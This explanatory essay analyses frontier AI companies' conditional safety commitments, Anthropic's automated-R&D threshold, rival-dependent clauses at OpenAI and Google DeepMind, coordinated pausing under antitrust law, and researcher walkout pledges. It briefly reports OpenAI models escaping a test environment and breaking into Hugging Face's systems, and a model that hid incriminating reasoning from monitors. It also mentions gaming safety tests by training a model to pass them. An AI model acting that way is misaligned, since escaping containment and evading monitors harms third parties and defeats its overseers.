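The automated-R&D threshold soon appeared in Anthropic's financial filings as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In the amended filing of 2 November, it disclosed that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also notes the new AI safety text in the amended filing.

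On 10 November Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. But the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a safety document dated the day before, states that the company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

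Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The acceleration test allows for this, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Acting on expectations also lets Anthropic respond earlier, since the research behind faster progress is already done by the time a benchmark trend reveals it. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, though METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures.

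The determination came just before the share sale of 19 November, which raised more than $81 billion according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A public statement against the company appeared the day before the sale, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) quotes the signatories' objection that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

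Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold, and the passages Zinner quotes do not identify a scenario in Appendix A. The lead scenario could apply if a highly capable model is imminent and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence seems unlikely to exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company with that fear could still be some months ahead, but it would struggle to show that no rival will catch up soon.

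The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures requires strong evidence about every close rival, and the November statements that Zinner describes contain none. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic therefore had no duty to delay in November. Its own plans for the threshold still apply, including the security research and the logging of AI development.

It is less clear whether the determination also triggers mandatory external review. The policy requires a full external review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold itself. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects of future models, it can maintain that no existing model is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply.

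## OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses that depend on rivals' safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set safeguards for their own models by default, but can treat a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to require less. Anthropic, by contrast, promises in Appendix A of its policy to show more restraint once competitors do.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, a High model could give someone with basic training meaningful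 help in making a known biological weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, includes a clause on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already create. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it:

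- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases such a system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which would be much harder to confirm. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The evidence that a rival's unreleased model has a similar effect would be in the rival's internal records.

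The clause is more complete than Karnofsky's sample escape clause, which had no provision for evidence. But OpenAI has not defined "comparable", "meaningfully" or "more protective", and it does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. A developer could also be more protective than a rival on one measure, such as resistance to misuse, and less protective on another, such as how easily its model can be monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

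OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and the clause does not require an outside body to agree that a rival has been careless. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The clause can relax only OpenAI's own rules, not its legal duties.

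Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other developers protect equally capable models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's own seem sufficient. Because OpenAI would not have formally lowered a requirement, it would not have to acknowledge a change or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders might still learn that the comparison influenced the decision, since OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

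### Google DeepMind's dependence on other developers

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) made the whole policy potentially conditional by stating that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It described the safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively. For a model that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost, it recommended security at about RAND's SL4, but emphasised that the whole field had to take this on.

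Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, no longer contains the sentence about adoption. It keeps the supporting argument that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This claim concerns what the safeguards can achieve and does not by itself permit the company to drop them.

Version 3.1 does let rivals' conduct influence decisions about particular models. Before releasing a model that crosses a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. One factor is what other publicly available models can do and how well they are protected. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

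Rivals' safeguards can also affect how Google DeepMind protects a model's files from theft. The company can meet the security level it recommends or judge a different level adequate, for example because its protections match or exceed those on similar models. It does not specify which similar models count. If they all had SL2 security, Google DeepMind could cite that to support using SL2 even where it recommended SL4. For models that can automate AI research, the security condition covers further development as well as release, so weak security elsewhere could help justify continuing work that would otherwise be delayed until the recommended level was met.

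### One careless release under the different policies

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and users can easily get around its filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have an equally capable model ready to release. The table shows how the rival's release could affect their decisions.

| Provision | What the company may do | Conditions | Who decides |
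|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | Lower the biological safeguards it requires | Confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgement, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and board oversight |
| OpenAI's ordinary review | Count the rival's model in the baseline risk | Its own safeguards must still sufficiently minimise the risk | The same |
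| Google DeepMind's release rule | Treat the risk added by its own release as low | The remaining risk must be acceptable | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind's security rule | Use security on similar models as evidence that its own is adequate | It must judge the security adequate | Google DeepMind |

These provisions allow both companies to relax their safeguards but do not require them to. OpenAI's adjustment clause has the strictest conditions. Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk do not require its safeguards to remain stronger than a rival's.

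Anthropic would have less room to relax its safeguards in this case, even though its competitor-related promises start from the weaker default. The careless release would not weaken its promise of ASL-3 protections for such models, nor would it trigger any of the stronger measures in Appendix A. As long as its policy stays unchanged, a developer that waits for rivals before adding safeguards can therefore have a higher minimum level of protection than one that starts with strong safeguards but may relax them in response to rivals.

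### The case that the clauses are honest

The argument for taking rivals into account is strongest when a malicious user can switch models. Suppose 100 people a year seek an AI model's help with an attack, and all 100 can get it from a careless rival's model. OpenAI's safeguards then don't keep any of them from getting help, and lowering those safeguards does no additional harm.

If only 80 of the 100 people can use the rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards still matter for the other 20. Safeguards that stop 95% of those 20 let one through, so 81 people get help in total. Weaker safeguards that stop 60% would still be more protective than the rival's, but they would let eight through, for a total of 88, or about 9% more. The framework does not specify whether that is a "meaningful" increase.

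Safeguards also burden ordinary users and the developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also expected Astra's safety checks to sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, these burdens bring little benefit. A developer that would relax its safeguards in that situation is more honest if it announces its conditions beforehand than if it promises never to relax them and later rewrites its policy.

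This reasoning is much weaker for harm that a model causes by pursuing goals its developer did not intend. A rival's uncontrolled model does not make OpenAI's uncontrolled model less dangerous, because each can cause separate accidents. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists the safeguards on other public models as a factor in judging misuse, but not among its considerations for releasing models that can automate AI research. OpenAI's adjustment clause covers all three of its tracked areas, including self-improvement, so protection against such harm depends on OpenAI strictly applying the condition about overall risk.

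### The case that they start a downward spiral

The clause was among the parts of OpenAI's new framework that drew criticism when it was published (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had anticipated the worry, explaining that its duty to stay more protective than the other developer was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

That duty keeps a developer's safeguards above those of its least careful rival, but the minimum falls whenever that rival's safeguards do. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with two careful developers at 8 and a careless one at 2, and both careful developers have OpenAI's clause. If they judge that the added risk is small, both may drop to just above 2. If the careless developer then falls to 1, they may drop again, to just above 1.

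The condition about overall risk should prevent a developer from reducing safeguards when that does real harm. However, each developer assesses its own change, and one that looks only at that change can miss the combined effect of several. If five developers relax their safeguards one after another, and each raises total risk by an amount it considers negligible, say 3%, the total rises by about 16% (1.03^5 ≈ 1.16).

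A clause of this kind can also discourage carelessness, as the matching condition did in the two-developer example. Two developers that begin with strong safeguards and relax them only in response to each other also avoid the problem of who goes first, because each can keep what it already has. But the conditions that protect the public from a race to the bottom also make OpenAI's clause a weak threat. OpenAI says only that it "could" adjust, and its duty to stay more protective leaves the careless rival with some of its advantage.

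OpenAI could also lower its safeguards because it wrongly concludes that a rival's are poor, which may give the rival a genuine reason to invoke a similar clause. Rigorous confirmation reduces that risk, and public acknowledgement gives the rival a chance to correct the record.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a leading rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This goes further than the adjustment clause or Anthropic's appendix, because OpenAI would help a rival finish first. The promise also does not depend on the rival slowing down.

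The careless release in the earlier example would not trigger this promise, since the project behind it would hardly count as safety-conscious. If the same rival had excellent safeguards and was close to success, the Charter would call on OpenAI to help it. The adjustment clause and the Charter therefore both depend on how careful OpenAI judges a competitor to be. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards and has no duty to assist if it judges the competitor careless, but it has no grounds to relax them and may have to stop competing if it judges the competitor careful. Under both commitments, OpenAI has a commercial interest in judging competitors careless.

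### Did OpenAI use the clause for GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI had an opportunity to use the clause when one of its models first reached a Critical threshold. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

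On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A larger training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical but judged its new safeguards sufficient, and it released the model on 3 September.

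OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September describe stronger safeguards and delays. None mentions the adjustment clause or cites a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to lower OpenAI's own requirements. The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and the announcements give no sign that OpenAI invoked the clause for the release.

OpenAI did not need the clause to release Astra, because it could decide under its ordinary rules that the safeguards were good enough. It also continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls instead of halting all development. This satisfied the framework only if those controls met the Critical standard it called for. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging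 Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in progress. OpenAI could use the rewrite to define the adjustment clause more precisely or to drop it.

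## Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that when one frontier model shows a sufficiently dangerous capability, its developer should pause and the other developers should then pause too. This settles who goes first, because the developer whose model failed always does. None of the three company policies requires a developer to stop work because a rival's model has failed a safety test. But antitrust law restricts agreements that limit competition, and it may forbid competitors from holding back products together as the paper proposes.

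### The five steps

The scheme begins with tests of every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, finding flaws in software or manipulating people. Alaga and Schuett do not set the level at which a model fails. They want it to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

In the second step, the developer of a failed model pauses its training, including fine-tuning, and delays its release. It does the same for similar models, restricts access to any already on the market, and stops publishing related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to give up releasing frontier models openly.

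Third, the other developers receive notice of the failure and pause the same activities for any of their own models that resemble the failed one. Fourth, the first developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds precautions. Fifth, work resumes once a model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one for failure, with harder and more varied tests.

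The rule applies whenever any participant's model fails, so pauses become more frequent as more developers join. Suppose each developer tests four models a year and each model has a 5% chance of failing. With three developers, the chance of at least one pause in a year is 46%, and with six it is 71%. A threshold that is acceptable in one company's own policy may therefore cause too many pauses when several companies share it.

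### Four ways to run the scheme

Alaga and Schuett compare four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the pause.

| Version | Who triggers a pause | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure after test results appear | Nobody formally, though whistleblowers may speak up | Bad publicity | Each developer for itself |
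| Pausing agreement | A developer that tells the others its model failed an outside test | The other developers | A contractual penalty, with an arbitrator for disputes | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor | Liability under the audit contract | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator that alerts the others after a failed test | The regulator, with powers to investigate | Fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

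Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start but the least reliable, and Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the others. They doubt that developers would sign a pausing agreement, and a developer that did sign could still decide to pay the penalty instead of pausing. A $1 billion penalty would not stop a developer that valued a two-month lead at $2 billion, so Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue. In a variant of the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, would require its members to promise to pause.

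Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, with less bias than a company testing itself, and its access to the models would help it notice breaches. The drawback is that a single organisation's judgement could cost developers billions of dollars. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could do the job. They want a legal requirement eventually, but warn that legislation is slow and that developers may lobby to weaken it.

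### One failed test and three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C all use the same auditor. Partway through training, A's new model fails the test because it gives a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon. B is training a model of similar size on similar data. C is training a smaller model, mainly for writing code.

| Developer | What it must stop | What it learns | How it could hold back |
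|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training and release of the failed model and similar ones, and related publications | The full results and, with luck, the cause | Train the model to pass the tests, or give the auditor a weaker version |
| B | Its own training run, and access to any similar model it already sells | That a model failed, in which area, and whether its own is similar | Dispute the similarity, or use the pause to improve its training methods |
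| C | The same as B if its model counts as similar, otherwise nothing | The same as B | Present its model as more specialised than it is |

C's duties depend on the meaning of "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave undefined. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures. C may continue if similarity is judged by size, but must stop if it is judged by training data and C used the same scientific papers as A.

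B would need details that A regards as trade secrets to judge for itself whether their models are similar. An auditor with access to both models can compare them and tell B only whether they are similar. Even that answer has some value to a competitor, since B learns that a model much like its own has reached a dangerous level of capability in biology.

B can also gain from the pause while following its rules. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to plan other projects for computers that a pause would leave idle. B might use its idle computers for small experiments that make its next training run more efficient. When the pause ended, B could combine those improvements with its full computing power and advance suddenly, which would defeat much of the pause's purpose. To prevent this, the rules have to slow research on capabilities as well as large training runs. That is difficult because some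 safety techniques also make models more capable.

The versions differ most at the end of the pause. B and C will probably want to resume before A, whose model has the known problem. Each can restart when it likes under voluntary pausing, but the auditor version makes both wait for permission, perhaps for months, because of a fault in a competitor's product.

### How US law treats a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning they condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or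 limit output are normally in this group. An agreement between developers to stop building and releasing models is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

The antitrust risk differs across the four versions of coordinated pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees little risk in truly voluntary pausing, because a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. An agreement to pause carries considerable risk of being treated as per se illegal, which means a court would not weigh its benefits. Using a mutual auditor falls between the two, because each developer contracts only with the auditor and the tests are objective, but one developer's failure still stops another's work. A legal requirement to pause removes the problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

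Making a pause reliable therefore conflicts with making it lawful. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties would help keep a pause in place, but Felstead points out that they also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A contract that binds each developer only if the others sign could be the main evidence against the developers in an antitrust case.

Justice Department guidance quoted by Felstead says that the agreement itself is the offence in criminal cases about price fixing, bid rigging or market division, whether or not anyone acts on it. If a court treated a pausing agreement the same way, A, B and C could be liable from the day they signed it, even if no model ever failed a test and triggered a pause.

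Developers would have some arguments for the milder test, the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football on television, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because a sports league cannot exist without some joint rules. Courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, such as a pause triggered by a failed safety test. But the milder test does not guarantee success, since the Court applied it in *NCAA* and still struck down the restrictions.

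### Whether safety counts as a justification

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the main purpose of a pause. The relevant precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price for contracts, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not replace that decision with their own.

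An argument that competition in AI is too dangerous looks much the same. Developers might do better by arguing that a pause improves the product, since customers value safe models and cannot test them. But that argument covers only part of the benefit because, as Felstead notes, a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not parties to any transaction. He thinks a court might still treat a monitored pause that follows a failed test more leniently, because the risks of frontier AI may be different in kind. On that reasoning, a general promise to slow progress would be harder to defend than the rule in the example, which applies to particular models for a particular reason.

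Antitrust specialists disagree about how far the law lets competitors cooperate on AI safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a group of them considered whether agreements between competitors to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. One thought the existing rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected to weighing harm to competition against benefits unrelated to competition, which they thought *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably forbids. This contributor also feared that if judges accepted safety as a justification, they would soon be asked to accept many other social goals.

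A company's lawyers may advise against a pause even if they expect to win in court. A lawsuit can last years, and a losing defendant pays three times the plaintiffs' losses. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal agencies do not object. If a six-month pause lowered the value of a subscription by $2 a month for 10 million subscribers, their losses would total $120 million, and the companies, if found liable, would owe $360 million.

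### Public statements and agreements

A company does not enter an agreement with its rivals merely by announcing what it would do if they paused. If company B reads company A's published policy and independently decides to pause, there is still no agreement, even though each has taken the other into account. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as a violation of Section 1. But if A and B first hold a call to settle when both will stop, the same pause looks like an agreement.

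For this reason, Alaga and Schuett advise developers to commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with each other. They say a developer that reports a dangerous capability should leave out its own plans to pause and should not encourage others to pause. This advice protects the companies, but it also makes it harder for them to set precise matching conditions. Anthropic's Appendix A is fairly safe by this standard because it sets out Anthropic's own conduct, names no competitor and does not require anyone else's consent.

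OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a leading rival and assist it is a harder case. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that stopping alone could count as a unilateral act. But the details of the assistance would be set in "case-by-case agreements". The rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one leaves the market.

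In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs seek to represent all paying subscribers in the United States and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

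The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies as an early sign of coordination. To win under Section 1, they will need more than evidence that the leaders liked the same proposal. Endorsing an essay is different from committing to slow down, and the reported public exchange included no dates, training limits or named models. But the case shows that public replies to a rival's offer can lead to a lawsuit within a week, even without a contract.

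### Safer routes

A public standard is the most familiar way for competitors to cooperate on safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to standards bodies' work on standards and to contractual joint research ventures. Bodies and ventures that notify the government can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, which in the subscription example would be $120 million instead of $360 million. The act would probably cover A, B and C if they designed a shared biological-weapons test, but probably not if they agreed to stop work when a model fails, because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow pauses that are demonstrably linked to a specific risk, transparent, temporary and open to review.

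An independent evaluator can make the arrangement easier to defend, and it spares competitors from exchanging secrets, but several companies have still promised to stop together. Felstead suggests studying whether a mutual auditor could qualify as a standards body, in which case courts would at least apply the rule of reason.

A request from an official would not stop private lawsuits, but US law offers more formal kinds of government involvement. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a proposed plan. The department may reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Even after a favourable letter, the department can still sue later, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence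 with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying those agreements out.

Congress could also pass an exemption, though which steps of the scheme it protected would depend on its wording. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. That would cover A's warning to B and C and their help in investigating the failure, but it would not clearly cover a promise by B and C to stop training. Amodei's request for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations has the same limit. A statute that required developers to pause would cover the pause, and Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

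The agencies could act sooner by issuing guidance. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors presumed some joint research lawful if at least three independent efforts remained as close substitutes. A pause by every frontier developer would leave no such efforts. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) extended the comment deadline to 21 May. New guidance could specify when the agencies would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason, but it would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

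### European Union law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. A coordinated pause would limit both. Alaga and Schuett warn that even communication between developers about plans to pause could break the rule.

Article 101 also makes prohibited agreements void. This matters for the second version of the scheme, which is enforced mainly through contractual penalties. If B kept training and the agreement was void, A and C could not collect the penalty.

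Article 101(3) of the treaty allows an otherwise prohibited agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short pause after a failed test might meet the first three conditions if a court accepted safer AI as progress. The fourth is hard to meet when a pause works only if every leading developer joins. The EU also exempts certain joint research agreements, but those rules are meant to help companies pool their skills to develop something rather than agree to stop.

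Legislation avoids much of this difficulty in Europe, as in the United States. Felstead points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. Developers can do this without any agreement among themselves. These requirements resemble the first and fourth steps of the scheme, but they do not include a general duty to pause when a competitor's model fails.

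### The charge that a pause protects incumbents

US officials were wary of cooperation between AI companies before the September proposals. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted the United States to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

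Three days after Amodei's essay, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the existing companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance on cooperation, and he dissented when the commission withdrew the old guidelines in 2024.

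The administration soon hardened its position, calling the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for conversations. Critics outside government made the same charge, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

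Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

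Alaga and Schuett, who designed the scheme, warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors. If developer A is six months ahead of developer B and both stop for six months, A is still six months ahead when they resume. During the pause, A can keep selling older models that do not resemble the failed one, without facing B's next release. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent, so that outside researchers can check them, and protecting whistleblowers. Several teams would have to take part in faking a failure, and any of their members could expose it.

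Another reply to Ferguson's objection is that a pause lets developers outside the scheme catch up with the leaders. If D, one such developer, is a year behind A and keeps working through the six-month pause, it could halve the gap. A pause that binds only the frontier developers therefore tends to preserve the order among them while helping those behind. The objection is stronger if the rules also make D pay for expensive audits before it can compete, or if A, B and C write the tests that D must pass.

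This is a stronger argument against letting companies design a pause than against having one. One of the Chamber's contributors rejected an exemption but wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public on their own. Alaga and Schuett also want public authorities to take over the decision eventually. But in September 2026, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which left the companies to consider a joint pause under existing antitrust law.

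## Conditional pledges and joint statements by AI researchers

Employees of frontier developers can make conditional commitments too. A researcher who stops work alone barely slows the company and may lose their job, but several hundred who stop together could delay its next model. A threshold pledge binds its signers only once enough people have signed, so early signers risk little.

### Assurance contracts

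Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains it with the example of a town about to flood. Only a dike at least six feet high will hold back the river. The table shows one resident's payoff under three rules.

| Rule | Helps, others refuse | Refuses, others refuse | Helps, others help | Refuses, others help |
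|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people agree | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Without a rule, each resident does better by refusing, whatever the others do. A resident who helps alone wastes the effort, and one who refuses while the others build still gets the dike. A threshold removes the risk of wasted effort, but residents are still tempted to leave the work to others. Requiring everyone to agree removes that temptation too, because a single refusal stops the project.

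The town may still flood if agreeing takes some small effort, such as a walk to the town hall, because residents who expect the others to refuse will stay at home. Tabarrok concludes that plain assurance contracts are fragile in large groups and among people who are unsure of each other's intentions.

Tabarrok points out that even people who would never knowingly leave a sacrifice to others will refuse to help if they expect the effort to be wasted. Researchers who worry about AI may be in this position. A plain threshold pledge suits such people well, provided they believe enough others will sign.

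### Paying signers if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. His simplest example, which Kling quotes in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, has ten people who would each get $100 of value from a project that costs $800. The organiser asks each for $80. If the project needs all ten and the other nine sign, the tenth gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing. If someone else refuses, each signer collects the bonus. Signing is better in both cases, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the bonus. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the supply of public goods.

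The result is weaker when the organiser does not know how much each person values the project. In one version of Tabarrok's model, values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. A profit-seeking organiser then asks for signatures from about half of a large group, and the contract succeeds only half the time. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who value a good above some minimum.

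Tabarrok's decision rule can be applied to a walkout. A self-interested researcher should sign if

value × P(decisive) ≥ cost × P(success) − payment × P(failure),

where P(decisive) is the chance that this one signature makes the difference, and the other two chances assume that the researcher signs. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, each as likely to sign as not, and the pledge takes effect at 100 signatures. The chance that exactly 99 of the others sign is 5.6%, and the chance that at least 99 do is 55.6%. If walking away costs $50,000 in pay, a researcher should sign only if success is worth about $490,000 to them personally. A $50,000 payment to signers if the pledge fails lowers that figure to $100,000.

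But payment could also attract people who have no intention of walking out. A court can enforce Tabarrok's contract, which obliges signers to pay money, but no organiser can make researchers stop work. Someone who planned to ignore the pledge could sign in the hope of a payment, and their signature might trigger a walkout that they did not join. If the pledge failed with 90 signers, the payments would total $4.5 million.

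### The May 2026 proposal for a walkout

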